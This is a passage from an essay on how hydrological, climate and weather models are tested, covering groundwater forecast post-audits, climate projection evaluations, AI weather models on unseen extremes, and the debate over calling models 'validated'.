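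Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, divides the record into three parts. The models learn from 1989–2008, the years 2009–2010 serve for choosing between versions, and 2011–2019 serve for the test. This is a good answer to the 1994 complaint about retuning, because the modeler can adjust a model as often as he likes against the middle period without using up the last one. The scores are Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies:

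NSE = 1 − Σ(computed flow − observed flow)² / Σ(observed flow − mean flow)²

A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average flow every day scores 0. Xia's own model, which conserves water and contains no neural network, had a median score of 0.863 on 602 British catchments, against 0.869 and 0.862 for two LSTMs. On 593 American catchments it scored 0.765, against 0.751 and 0.754. On 505 drier Australian catchments, which Xia had not used in developing the model, it scored 0.778, against 0.762 and 0.753. When he averaged several versions of each model, the LSTMs scored higher in Britain and America, by about 0.01 or less.

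These are strong results, but the test years were chosen by date rather than by climate, so this is not a differential test. The near-tie is also a case of non-uniqueness. One model tracks water through a set of stores and the others have no explicit stores, yet nobody could tell from these scores which kind describes the catchments better.

*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) also applied something like a proxy-basin test, in this case to learned models. It divided 892 gauging stations at random into two halves, trained a model on each half and predicted every river with the model trained on the other half. The median score was 0.60 on the Kling–Gupta efficiency, another measure on which 1 is perfect. Because the split was random, many of the test stations probably had close neighbours in the training half, so the result may be too optimistic for a region with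 no gauges.

A model with a good overall score can still predict peak flows poorly. *EvoBench* (2026) uses data from 2011–2022 to compare models trained on data up to 2010. The LSTM had a better Nash–Sutcliffe score than the US National Water Model. But on days when flow was in the top 1 percent, the LSTM underpredicted it by 34 percent, compared with 13 percent for the National Water Model. The National Water Model's calibration period may overlap the test years, which may have improved its results. The LSTM might be the better choice for planning a reservoir, but probably not for issuing flood warnings.

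Researchers can also test a model on weather that no record contains. *HydroTuring* (2026) describes 11 such checks on a publicly released LSTM for flood forecasting, which passed five and failed six. The model correctly produced more runoff from a wetter catchment and kept runoff within the limits set by the rainfall. But when the testers gave it the same month of weather in hourly and in daily steps, the two runoff totals differed by 74 percent of the rainfall. No held-back streamflow record would have revealed this fault. The testers used artificial inputs for an average catchment, however, so the model might do better on a real one.

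### How far a pass carries

A pass supports predictions of the quantity tested. Models A and B would both pass a split-sample test on heads, however many years the modeler held back, and would still disagree about travel times. Refsgaard reports a real case from the Kolar catchment in India. After his team calibrated and tested a model with 26 adjustable parameters, they spent two and a half weeks measuring soils and vegetation, then recalibrated the model within much narrower limits. The new version simulated the streamflow no better than the old one. The team believed it described the catchment more realistically, but they could not show this from the streamflow record.

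Passing the test also supports predictions only for conditions like those tested, and in Australia a 15 percent change in rainfall was enough to matter. Testing under contrasting conditions doesn't expose every fault either. Model B, for example, would still match the heads in a long drought.

A differential test on the same river may be all the evidence a reservoir manager needs to plan the next ten years, but nobody can hold back 10,000 years of data on a waste repository. The nearest substitute is a natural analogue, such as an ore body where groundwater has been moving uranium for far longer than that. It is like a proxy basin, except that it substitutes for a long record as well as for another site. The repository's rock, water and waste will differ from the analogue's, so anyone who relies on the analogue has to argue that the differences do not matter.

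## How models that fitted the past performed later

A hydrologist who forecasts water levels ten years ahead can later measure the actual levels and compare them with the forecast. This comparison, called a post-audit, provides evidence on a premise logic cannot settle, that a good fit to the past does not guarantee a good fit to the future. According to the USGS's *Refinement of Ground-Water System Understanding Through Time*, post-audits reveal the size and kind of a model's forecasting errors and suggest how to improve the model. Hydrologists have published few post-audits.

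### Five groundwater forecasts

In 1968, T. W. Anderson published a model of the Salt River and lower Santa Cruz River basins in central Arizona, calibrated on about 40 years of data, from 1923 to 1964. The model forecast how far water levels would fall between 1965 and 1974. Konikow (1986), in *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, compared this forecast with the changes measured in 77 wells and found a poor correlation. The predicted declines were too large by 73 feet (22 metres) on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet (14 metres).

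The forecast had assumed far too much pumping, which was enough to explain the average error. But if pumping had been the only problem, the forecast should have been worst where the assumed pumping was furthest from the actual amount, and Konikow found no such pattern. He suspected that the model was also at fault, because it treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional and ignored the sinking of the land. For someone deciding how deep to drill, the scatter matters a great deal. Even if Anderson had corrected every forecast by the average error, a typical one would still have been off by about 47 feet. (In 1986 Konikow called the post-audit "a valuable method of verifying a model". Six years later he and Bredehoeft wanted the profession to drop the word.)

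Konikow and Bredehoeft had built their own model of an 18-kilometre stretch of the Arkansas River valley in Colorado, where irrigation affects the salinity of the groundwater. They calibrated it on a single year of data, from 1971 to 1972. By February 1982 the salinity had not followed the trend they predicted, so Person and Konikow (1986) revised the model in *Recalibration and predictive reliability of a solute-transport model*. The original model had predicted water levels well, which showed that one year of data was enough to calibrate the flow. To improve the salinity predictions, Person and Konikow had to add the movement of salt through the unsaturated ground above the water table. They also re-examined the formula for estimating salinity from electrical conductance. When they ran the revised model with the 1971–72 conditions repeated every year, the average salinity for 1982 was still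 about 10 percent too low. Using the recorded salinity of the irrigation water brought it within 3 percent. They concluded that calibrating the salt transport accurately requires at least four years of samples.

A 1965 model of the Blue River basin, a heavily irrigated part of southeastern Nebraska, made a more accurate forecast, but only because its errors largely cancelled each other. Like the 1968 Arizona model, it was an electrical circuit in which voltage represented head and current represented flow. Such circuits obeyed the same flow equations that programs like MODFLOW solve. The USGS reports that the water-level declines forecast for 1982 were roughly similar in size to the measured ones, though the measured pattern was more complex. But the modelers had greatly underestimated how much water farmers would pump. With the true amount, the model would have predicted much larger declines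 than occurred, because its storage coefficient (C in the strip aquifer) was apparently too low and the model underestimated how much of the pumped water would come from other sources, such as streams.

In Avra Valley, near Tucson in Arizona, another circuit model missed the actual water-level declines up to 1985 by as much as 50 to 100 feet (15 to 30 metres). According to the USGS's *Postaudit of head and transmissivity estimates and ground-water flow models*, the error arose because the forecasters had put the pumping in the wrong places, not because of the total amount they assumed. The USGS also tested a version of a later computer model of the valley with less water flowing in from a neighbouring valley and more from the surrounding mountains. This version fitted the water levels of 1940, before large-scale pumping, significantly better, but not those of 1940–85.

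The upper Coachella Valley in California was one of the three cases in Konikow and Bredehoeft's 1992 paper. The aquifer there has been replenished with Colorado River water since 1973. In *Evaluation of a Ground-Water Flow and Transport Model*, Reichard and Meadows (1992) took a model published in 1978 and ran it for the years 1979 to 1986. Water levels near the recharge site rose by 300 to 400 feet (90 to 120 metres) in 1985 and 1986. To simulate this rise, they had to increase the storage coefficient from 0.02 to between 0.10 and 0.15. With the old value, a given volume of added water would raise the level at least five times as far, if none of it flowed away sideways. They also had to increase the transmissivity, because the water now filled a thicker part of the sediments. The years were generally wetter, and streams and underground flow from a mountain pass seem to have supplied more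 water than earlier studies had estimated.

Mary Anderson and William Woessner reviewed five post-audits in 1992 and found that none of the forecasts had been accurate. Because so few post-audits existed then, their five almost certainly overlap with the cases above, and the review adds little independent evidence.

### Why the forecasts failed

| Site | Wrong assumptions about the future | Wrong concept or parameters |
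|---|---|---|
| Central Arizona | Too much pumping | Two dimensions instead of three and no land subsidence (both suspected) |
| Arkansas River valley | Constant salinity in the irrigation water | No salt movement through unsaturated ground |
| Blue River basin | Too little pumping | Storage too low, other sources of water underestimated |
| Avra Valley | Pumping in the wrong places | Different parameters suited different periods |
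| Upper Coachella Valley | Too little natural recharge | Storage too low, vertical differences ignored |

Errors in a groundwater forecast can come from a wrong guess about pumping rather than from the model of the ground. Hydrologists cannot be expected to know what farmers will plant in ten years, but they can publish forecasts for several pumping rates. Later, they can rerun the model with the actual rate to see how much of the error remains. This sometimes makes the forecast look worse, as it did in the Blue River case.

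Short calibration records contributed to several of the failures. According to the USGS, post-audits commonly find that the calibration period was too short to capture important elements of the system. What happened during that period can matter more than its length. In the Blue River basin, only the northern part had seen a significant decline by 1965, so the record contained little information about how the rest of the basin would respond to heavy pumping.

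The strip aquifer shows how a model that fitted the past can fail later. Suppose the strip is a kilometre wide and model A is correct, so rain supplies 2,740 cubic metres of water a day. As long as the town pumps less than that, the river gains water overall. The modeler has fixed the river's head at zero, which is realistic while the river flows. If the town later pumps 10,000 cubic metres a day, the model draws the other 7,260 from the river, and the computed heads settle at a new level. But if the river carries only 5,000 cubic metres a day, it runs dry, and the real heads keep falling. No data from the earlier period could have exposed this error, because the river's limited flow had not yet affected the heads.

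*Valid Now. Valid Later?*, a conference talk on groundwater models, describes several regional models in Texas that had calibrated well. But their boundary conditions and parameters gave unrealistic results when the aquifers came under more stress than in the past.

Sometimes the whole concept behind a model is wrong. Bredehoeft estimated that such surprises occur in roughly 25 percent of model analyses, according to an editorial by Voss (2005). In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft had no ready remedy except to collect as many kinds of data as possible and remain willing to change the concept. He thought the problem was worse for long forecasts but that models were still usable.

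Even a rough figure for the chance that a model's underlying concept is wrong helps a modeler who uses Bayes' rule. The hydrologist who was almost 99 percent sure of a travel time of 87 years had assumed that one of her three models was right. If there is a 25 percent chance that the concept behind all three is wrong, her figure falls to about 74 percent, plus the chance that the concept is wrong but the travel time is still 87 years. She may have good reasons to think her site is simpler than most, but she should be able to say what they are.

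### Projections of global warming

Climate modelers have a better record than hydrologists, at least for global average temperature. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming observed from each one's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four predicted too much warming and three predicted too little.

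Emissions play much the same role in these projections as pumping does in a groundwater forecast. Climate scientists express their effect as radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. To judge the physics separately from the guesses about emissions, Hausfather and colleagues calculated

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here TCR is the transient climate response, ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing due to human activity, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, taken as 3.7 watts per square metre. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

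The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen's team at NASA published in 1988. Its middle scenario, which the team considered perhaps the most plausible of three, overestimated later warming by about 54 percent. But the forcing in that scenario also rose 27 percent faster than it did in reality, mainly because the team expected more methane and halocarbons. Adjusting for the difference in forcing (1.54 / 1.27) reduces the overestimate to about 21 percent, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison. Correcting the inputs therefore improved this forecast, whereas it would have made the one for the Blue River basin worse.

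Some of the other successes were also partly due to luck. Several models from the 1970s were too sensitive because they assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to a change in forcing, without the delay caused by the oceans taking up heat. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors partly cancelled. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change in temperature. J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 once they accounted for forcing. The average across all the projections was 0.69 by either measure.

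"Consistent" is also a fairly weak standard when the uncertainty is large. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection counts as consistent by both measures, but its corrected skill score ranges from −0.11 to 0.94. Still, Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models systematically predicted too much or too little warming. The early projections are impressive because people then thought the world had been cooling for decades.

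Torbjörn Törnqvist and three colleagues carried out a similar check for sea level in 2025. Satellites have now measured global sea level for more than 30 years, and Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes the projections of the mid-1990s as remarkably accurate. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had projected a most likely rise of 8 centimetres, and the observed rise was 9. But the panel had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres. Since the total was only 1 centimetre too low, its estimates for the other contributions must have been about 1 centimetre too high altogether. These partly offsetting errors would matter if the ice sheets came to dominate sea-level rise. According to SciTechDaily, current projections include the possibility of an unlikely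 but catastrophic ice-sheet collapse this century. Thirty years without such a collapse provide little test of how well a model would predict one.

Models have a weaker record for particular regions. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how simulated climate trends compare with observed ones. According to *Confronting climate models with observations*, on the US government's climate website, the models captured many global trends, including rising temperatures and heavier downpours, but often misrepresented long-term changes in temperature and circulation in regions such as the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science* also describes discrepancies accumulating at regional scales, but does not treat them as weakening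 the case for cutting emissions.

The contrast between global and regional results helps explain why groundwater forecasts did so much worse. The Earth's average temperature depends mainly on a global energy budget, and regional errors can offset one another in the average, but a farmer in central Arizona needs to know the water level in one well. It would be fairer to compare the planet's average warming with the average decline over a whole basin, but even the basin-wide forecast in Arizona was off by 73 feet, mostly because of the pumping.

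Models can be checked this way only years after they make their projections. Hausfather and colleagues describe virtually all the models they tested as obsolete for practical use. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses an older set of projections because the newest ones start in 2020, too recently to evaluate.

### Weather models and extremes they have not seen

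Weather forecasters can check their predictions sooner. They can also study the effect of a limited record directly by using machine-learned models, which are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. Many of these models contain no equations from physics, so researchers can remove one kind of event from the training data and test whether the model can still predict it.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model named FourCastNet could predict cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They trained some versions on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For others, they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all cyclones of Category 3 or higher. This removed a quarter of the data, so as a control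 they trained further versions with a random quarter removed that contained no such storms. They tested all the versions on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018–2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

The versions trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather as well as the others, and cyclone paths about as well. But the storms in their forecasts stopped strengthening at around 980 hectopascals. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. The versions trained with a random quarter of the data removed did not have this problem, so the cause was the missing storms and not the smaller amount of data.

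Models did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data. They could forecast strong storms in that basin to some extent, apparently by learning from storms elsewhere. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics had not helped in this way, probably because different physical processes drive them. A gap in the record therefore does less harm if the record contains similar events from another place. This also supports testing a streamflow model on a neighbouring catchment.

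*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts for places where the temperature or wind in 2018 or 2020 went beyond anything in the records for 1979–2017. It counts 162,751 heat records in 2020, though one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points and times. Three learned models mostly beat the European weather centre's high-resolution physics model on ordinary days, but the physics model did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. The further the weather went beyond the old record, the more the learned models underestimated it.

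In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison was unfair. The learned models in the April study each gave a single forecast and had been trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 40 degrees, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42. A model that predicts the average will forecast 39, below the record, even if it has the probabilities exactly right. A single run of a physics model may forecast 42.

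Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, 39 to 45 percent of heat records over land were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent and 11 to 21 percent for two learned models. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to 9 to 16 percent, but the learned models still gave better probabilities. Their advantage was smaller when the researchers used measurements from weather stations. In that comparison, 50 to 52 percent of records were hotter than every forecast from the learned models, and 62 to 63 percent were hotter than every forecast in the uncorrected physics ensemble.

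The 2022 results are a good reply to the claim that learned models are worse at forecasting record heat. Physics World (2026) reported that Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke had suspected the probabilistic models would run into similar limits, and the results count against that for heat. But Wessel and colleagues tested one variable in one year, and they do not rule out that learned models have trouble going beyond their training data. A temperature that is new for London may also appear many times in the training data for Madrid. Sun and colleagues set a harder test by removing strong cyclones across the whole tropics from the training data.

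Even the newer models have mixed results on cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 cyclones. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, one of the learned models that Wessel and colleagues had tested predicted the location better than the physics ensemble. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10 percent.

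### How much a few cases can show

All five audits found failures, but five is a small sample. If 45 percent of all groundwater forecasts were accurate, audits of five randomly chosen forecasts would all find failures about 5 percent of the time. These five were also not a random sample. Person and Konikow re-examined the Arkansas River model because its salinity forecast had been wrong, and a hydrologist may have less reason to publish an audit of a forecast that went as expected. Several of the models also date from the 1960s, before modern calibration methods.

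The audits also don't share a definition of "accurate". The Arkansas River model predicted water levels well but salinity badly, so whether it failed depends on which of the two a user needed to predict. These cases therefore cannot provide a failure rate for groundwater models in general.

These results justify caution, because the modelers had calibrated their models carefully and still could not tell from the fit how large the errors would be. The same causes of error also recur at different sites. An official who receives a forecast of water levels should ask how much it depends on assumed pumping, and whether the calibration period included anything like the conditions ahead. If the forecast has no error estimate, it is better to start from the 47-foot scatter in central Arizona than to assume there is no error.

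A record of failures cannot show that success is impossible. Oreskes and colleagues write that a model's predictive value is "always open to question". Their argument is a logical one, so failed forecasts do not strengthen it, and it would hold equally if every post-audit had found a perfect forecast. The failures do weaken the assumption that a model is reliable because it fits the past, though projections of global temperature show that some models remain reliable for decades.

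Even the good record covers only short periods compared with those that nuclear waste forecasts require. The longest projection that Hausfather and colleagues checked ran for 40 years, while a forecast for a waste repository has to cover at least 10,000 years.

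## What the word "validated" can mean

A hydrologist whose model has predicted ten years of water levels to within a metre may call it validated. She could mean that it passed this test, that it is good enough for a town's next water plan, or that it describes the ground correctly. The measurements show whether it passed, and they may give the town good reason to use it. But nobody can show that it describes the ground correctly, because natural systems are open and different models can fit the same data. In the dispute over the word, people often attacked one of these claims while their opponents defended another.

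### The case against the word

Bredehoeft and Konikow objected to "validated" in 1993 because the public hears it as "correct". Oreskes and colleagues went further, writing that many authors who rely on "validated" models clearly want readers to take the models as true. They cited Konikow and Bredehoeft's long experience with scientists and officials as evidence of how listeners understand the word. This is weaker evidence than a survey, but the claim is easy to believe.

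They also objected that "verify" and "validate" are affirmative words, which encourage modelers to report success. Ordinary usage supports this objection. Someone can say "we evaluated the model and it failed", but "we validated the model and it failed" sounds like a contradiction.

As an example, Oreskes and colleagues quote the Sandia contractors, who had included "a strategy for demonstrating compliance" in the first step of validation. The quotation is rather selective, because the phrase comes from a passage about choosing models that bear on the regulations, and Davis and colleagues also quoted Popper's advice to try as hard as possible to overthrow one's own solution. A second example is stronger. In its 1986 assessment, the Department of Energy compared possible repository sites with a list of disqualifying conditions and concluded that Yucca Mountain was "not disqualified". Oreskes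 and colleagues point out that this treats the site as safe until someone shows otherwise.

The contractors' own verdicts have a similar weakness. They held that a test can only find a model "invalid" or "not invalid", so passing a test does not show that the model is valid. Suppose a model predicts that the head in a well will fall by 6 metres, and the crew measures a fall of 5. The model is invalid if the measurement is accurate to within half a metre, but "not invalid" if it is accurate only to within a metre and a half. A less accurate measurement can therefore make a model pass. Davis and colleagues recognized this problem and wrote that uncertain data make it harder to conclude that a model is acceptable, and that confidence comes only from "not invalid" results over a wide range of conditions.

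The USGS sided with the critics in its memorandum of February 1993. The acting chief of its Office of Ground Water told staff to replace "validation" and "verification" with the terms that Konikow and Bredehoeft had proposed, including "model testing", "history matching" and "benchmarking". According to the memorandum, a new term does not change how much confidence a model deserves, but it may help to convey that level of confidence to readers and remind the modelers of it.

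Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, proposed "evaluation" as the general replacement for "validation". She wrote that "calling a model validated does not make it valid", though she did not think that better words would remove the uncertainty in large models. She also noticed that most scientists know the limits of their models but still describe the results in affirmative language in public.

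### Validation for a stated use

The main reply to the critics is that "validated" need not mean "true". Rykiel wrote in 1996 that a validated model is one that is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. Before testing, the modeler has to specify three things:

- the purpose of the model
- the criteria it must meet
- the context in which people will use it, including conditions that everyone takes for granted

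Rykiel considers it misleading to call a model validated without stating the purpose, criteria and context. Modelers most often forget the context. In Rykiel's example, a model of the vegetation on Mount Saint Helens might assume that the volcano does not erupt. Ecologists could validate the model for quiet periods. An eruption would not show that they had been wrong to do so, but they would need to test the model again before using it on fresh ash.

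He found that ecologists seldom stated their criteria and often just asked readers to agree that the curves matched. As a starting point, he suggested that a model's most important outputs should fall within the 95 percent confidence interval of the data at least 75 percent of the time. He admitted that any such threshold is a convention, like the 5 percent level for statistical significance. Like the contractors' test, this one is also easier to pass when the data are noisier, because the intervals are wider.

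The ecologist Hal Caswell had drawn a related distinction in 1976. According to the National Academies, he thought of models as objects made for particular tasks, like hammers and screwdrivers. He said that engineers' tests can validate a model meant for prediction, but that scientists can only corroborate or refute a model meant for understanding how a system works. Many models serve both purposes, and one can pass the first kind of test while failing the second. For example, a farmer can rely on the heads from Model B of the strip aquifer to decide how deep to drill, but readings from the river gauge refute the model as an account of where the water goes.

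Rykiel did not think "confirmed", the word Oreskes and colleagues proposed, was better than "validated". His dictionary listed "confirm", "corroborate", "validate" and "verify" as synonyms, so the public has no reason to think "confirmed" is the more modest claim. He also doubted that scientists could translate all their technical terms into neutral language, and preferred to educate the audience. His objection to "confirmation" is fair, but it does not affect the 1994 paper's other suggestion, to grade a model's fit from excellent to poor. Rykiel himself recommended that modelers give general audiences performance figures instead of declaring a model valid.

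The philosopher Wendy Parker has a deeper objection to "confirmation" in *Model Evaluation* (2020). She shares the worry about overconfidence in the 1994 paper, but points out that modelers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so it makes little sense to seek evidence that the whole model is true. If they say that a good match "confirms the model", people may also start to trust its other results, even though the false assumptions could have made those results wrong. She thinks modelers should test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose.

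Parker calls a model adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. In her example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether a storm surge will exceed a hazardous level within 48 hours. Whether their model is adequate depends on the coast, the forecasters, their method, and circumstances such as whether the climate is like today's. So a model that is adequate when a hydrologist uses it may not be adequate in a planning office where nobody knows its weak points.

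Tsang (1989), in *A Broad View of Model Validation*, had already limited the word in a similar way. He wrote that there is no validated model "in the generic sense". In his view, modelers can validate a model for a given process, such as the rise of warm water, by comparing it with an experiment. They can also validate a model for a given site, but only within the range of the field observations used for the comparison.

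Oreskes and colleagues thought that "valid" might suit a general computer program with no known flaws, but that it is clearly misleading for the results of a model of a particular place. Tsang, by contrast, held that nobody should speak of validating a program, because validation is about whether the equations and inputs suit the real system. They disagree purely about wording, since both accept that a sound program can give wrong results for a particular valley.

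### The engineers' definitions

Engineers have been the least patient with the critics. Roache (1998), who works on computer simulations of fluid flow, wrote in *Verification of Codes and Calculations* that Oreskes and colleagues had no intuitive grasp of error tolerance, range of applicability or common sense, and dismissed their argument as "effete philosophizing". He borrows slogans from earlier writers to describe verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". He regards both words as technical terms and thinks it pointless to look them up in a dictionary.

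Roache has a point about dictionaries, which Oreskes and colleagues cite in their 1994 notes for both verification and validation. But he is wrong that they ignored range of applicability. They discussed Tsang's proposal to validate models within a stated range, and rejected it because even within that range the data do not single out one model. They also addressed error tolerance, since they wanted modelers to report the precision and accuracy of the fit. Roache also conceded that "mere semantics" can become vitally important when modelers deal with regulators such as the EPA, which was the setting Oreskes and colleagues were writing about.

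Ten years later he found that engineers did not agree on the word either. Roache (2008), in *Validation*, quotes the definition that his field commonly cites, in which validation is the process of determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". He lists three questions that it leaves open:

- Does validation include a decision on whether the model is accurate enough?
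- Does it require experimental data?
- Does it require a specific intended use?

Each question has two possible answers, so the definition has eight readings. Roache admits that people in these debates, including himself, have sometimes switched sides.

On data, he insists that "no experimental data means no validation". He disagrees with Rykiel on the other two questions. He thinks people can compare a model with an experiment without having a specific use in mind, and that deciding whether the accuracy is good enough belongs to a later step, because an error of 5 percent may be acceptable in one project and not in another. By contrast, a 2006 guide from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), known as V&V 10, and a 2004 paper by William Oberkampf and two colleagues include that decision in validation. Both also say that engineers should set the tolerance before they make the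 comparison.

Roache prefers the method of a second ASME standard, V&V 20, which gives a number instead of a verdict. In simplified form, the modeler calculates

E = computed value − measured value

u = √(u_model² + u_data²)

where u_model and u_data are the standard uncertainties of the computed and measured values. Suppose a model predicts that a head will fall by 6 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.4 metres, and the wells show a fall of 5 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.3. Then E is 1 metre and u is 0.5, so the hydrologist reports that the model overestimated the fall by about a metre, give or take half a metre. The town decides whether it can live with that.

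Roache's definition is honest and useful, but it makes the word "validated" even more likely to mislead outsiders, because engineers can complete a validation and find that the model is poor. Roache himself warned analysts not to endorse a code as "validated" if it is clearly unsatisfactory for any reasonable application.

Roache also rejects the premise that Bredehoeft and Konikow took from Popper. According to the bookseller Blackwell's, he disputes in a later book that scientists can only falsify theories, and argues that even if this were true of theories, it would not follow for computational models such as climate models. Rykiel had also pointed out that many philosophers do not accept falsification as the ultimate test of science.

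The second part of Roache's argument is right about some uses of the word. Popper was concerned with universal statements. No number of experiments can prove that Darcy's law holds in every bed of sand, but one sound experiment could refute it. The claim that a model's errors stayed below 25 centimetres in ten particular years is not universal, and anyone with the records can check it. If "validated" means only this, Popper's argument gives no reason to avoid the word. But the records cannot prove that the errors will stay below 25 centimetres in the next ten years. Non-uniqueness also prevents anyone from proving the model true, and that problem does not depend on Popper's argument.

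### One model and two decisions

Comparing two very different uses of the same model makes it easier to see what depends on the intended use. An example is a model of a desert aquifer with the shape of the earlier strip, 10 kilometres long, 1 kilometre wide and 50 metres thick, with a river at one end. A quarter of the aquifer's volume is pore space, and only half a millimetre of rain soaks in each year. A town wants to pump 500 cubic metres of water a day for the next ten years, and a waste agency wants to bury radioactive material halfway along the strip.

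In ten years the town would remove about 1.83 million cubic metres. Suppose all of it comes from storage, and each square metre of the aquifer gives up 0.2 cubic metres of water when the water table falls by a metre. The average fall is then

1,830,000 / (10,000,000 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91 metres

The agency needs to know how long water takes to reach the river. At a distance x from the ridge, the water advances at a speed of R x / (n b), where R is the recharge, n is the share of pore space and b is the thickness. Adding up the time from x to the river at L gives

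t = (n b / R) × ln(L / x)

From halfway along the strip, this comes to about 17,300 years.

Suppose the climate becomes wetter and the recharge doubles. Over ten years the extra rain adds 50,000 cubic metres of water, which would reduce the fall in the water table by at most 2.5 centimetres, a change the town would hardly notice. But the travel time drops to about 8,700 years, so a site that seemed to meet a 10,000-year requirement no longer does.

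With Rykiel's three items filled in, the two uses look like this:

| | Water supply plan | Waste repository |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast the average water level in ten years | Show that the waste stays out of the river |
| Criterion | An error of at most 25 centimetres | A travel time of more than 10,000 years |
| Context | Present climate, planned pumping | Any climate and any use of the ground over 10,000 years |
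| Direct test | Earlier decades of pumping, later a post-audit | None |

If the town has a record of a decade with similar pumping, a hydrologist can leave it out of calibration and test the model against it. If the model passes, she has validated it in Rykiel's sense, and the critics would have little to object to except the word "validated". Oreskes thinks that modelers can and should use short-term output to evaluate their models, but she advises against long-range prediction of a single definite outcome.

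The same test would give the agency almost no useful information, because the fall in the water table depends mainly on how much water the aquifer releases from storage, whereas the travel time depends on the recharge and the pore space. Davis and colleagues warned about this kind of mismatch. They wrote that US regulators were interested in concentrations, total amounts and travel times of contaminants, and that modelers should test a repository model against quantities such as pressure only as a last resort.

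No definition offered in the dispute would let the agency call its forecast validated by comparing it directly with what happened. Roache requires data, and data from the next 10,000 years don't exist yet. Tsang limits validation to the range of the observations. He added that a repository is harder to model than a dam or an oil field, because modelers have to predict tiny concentrations over kilometres and thousands of years. They must do this from few boreholes, since drilling too many might damage the rock. Rykiel accepts that a lack of data can make validation impossible. The Sandia contractors stated that nobody can ever validate such a model, but they kept the word "validation" for the process of building confidence in it.

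### Who decides what is good enough

If validation means meeting a standard, someone has to set that standard. Davis and colleagues said that the regulator would have to decide what counts as "adequate" and that the decision would be subjective. They thought it should depend on how relevant the tests are to the intended use, how well the model did in them, how many tests are enough, and how well the model's description of the site agrees with the data, but they gave no threshold. Oreskes and colleagues replied that a model can be adequate for showing compliance with regulations that are themselves inadequate.

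Oreskes and colleagues made a similar point against Tsang, who had noted that some performance criteria are impossible to meet. In fractured rock, for example, modelers probably can't predict a tracer's concentration at one point and moment. Tsang suggested replacing such a criterion with a more plausible one that is "still acceptable for the problem at hand", such as the total concentration over a region and a period. Oreskes and colleagues asked, "Who decides what is plausible and what is acceptable?"

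Tsang's example is harmless, since people downstream may care more about the total than about the concentration at one point. But the same approach could go wrong with the desert aquifer. If the agency allows for doubled recharge, its site fails the 10,000-year requirement. If it then restricts the context to the present climate, or lowers the requirement to 8,000 years, the site passes, although nobody has learned anything new about the ground. Rykiel considers narrowing the context a legitimate response to a failed test. That is reasonable for the town because it can promise to pump less, but the agency cannot promise that the climate will stay dry.

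Setting the criterion before seeing the results would help, as it does with Beven's limits of acceptability. Roache considers it extreme to insist that engineers fix the tolerance in advance, because this ties the validation to one project. For a controversial public decision, that seems to be an advantage, although it does not settle who should choose the criterion. That choice depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, and hydrologists have no special authority over it.

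### Which disagreements are left

Official usage has moved towards the critics without settling on one word. An EPA white paper (1994) cited both Konikow and Bredehoeft's paper and the one in *Science*, but still set out procedures for "model validation" that combined peer review with statistical measures. By 2007 the National Research Council was calling "evaluation" the contemporary word. It reported that people had earlier tried to replace "validation" with "history matching" and then with "quality assurance", and that some of the older terms implied a one-time approval. Parker quotes its definition of evaluation, which amounts to judging whether and when a model suits its intended purpose. Rykiel had called nearly the same thing validation eleven years earlier.

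*Models, validation, and applied geochemistry* (2012) describes the usual meaning of validation as common in engineering and seemingly useful in law, but contrary to scientific practice. That same year, the journal *Ground Water* reprinted the 1993 editorial in a celebration of ideas that had influenced generations of hydrogeologists, and Bredehoeft and Konikow (2012) looked back on it in *Reflections on our Model Validation editorial*.

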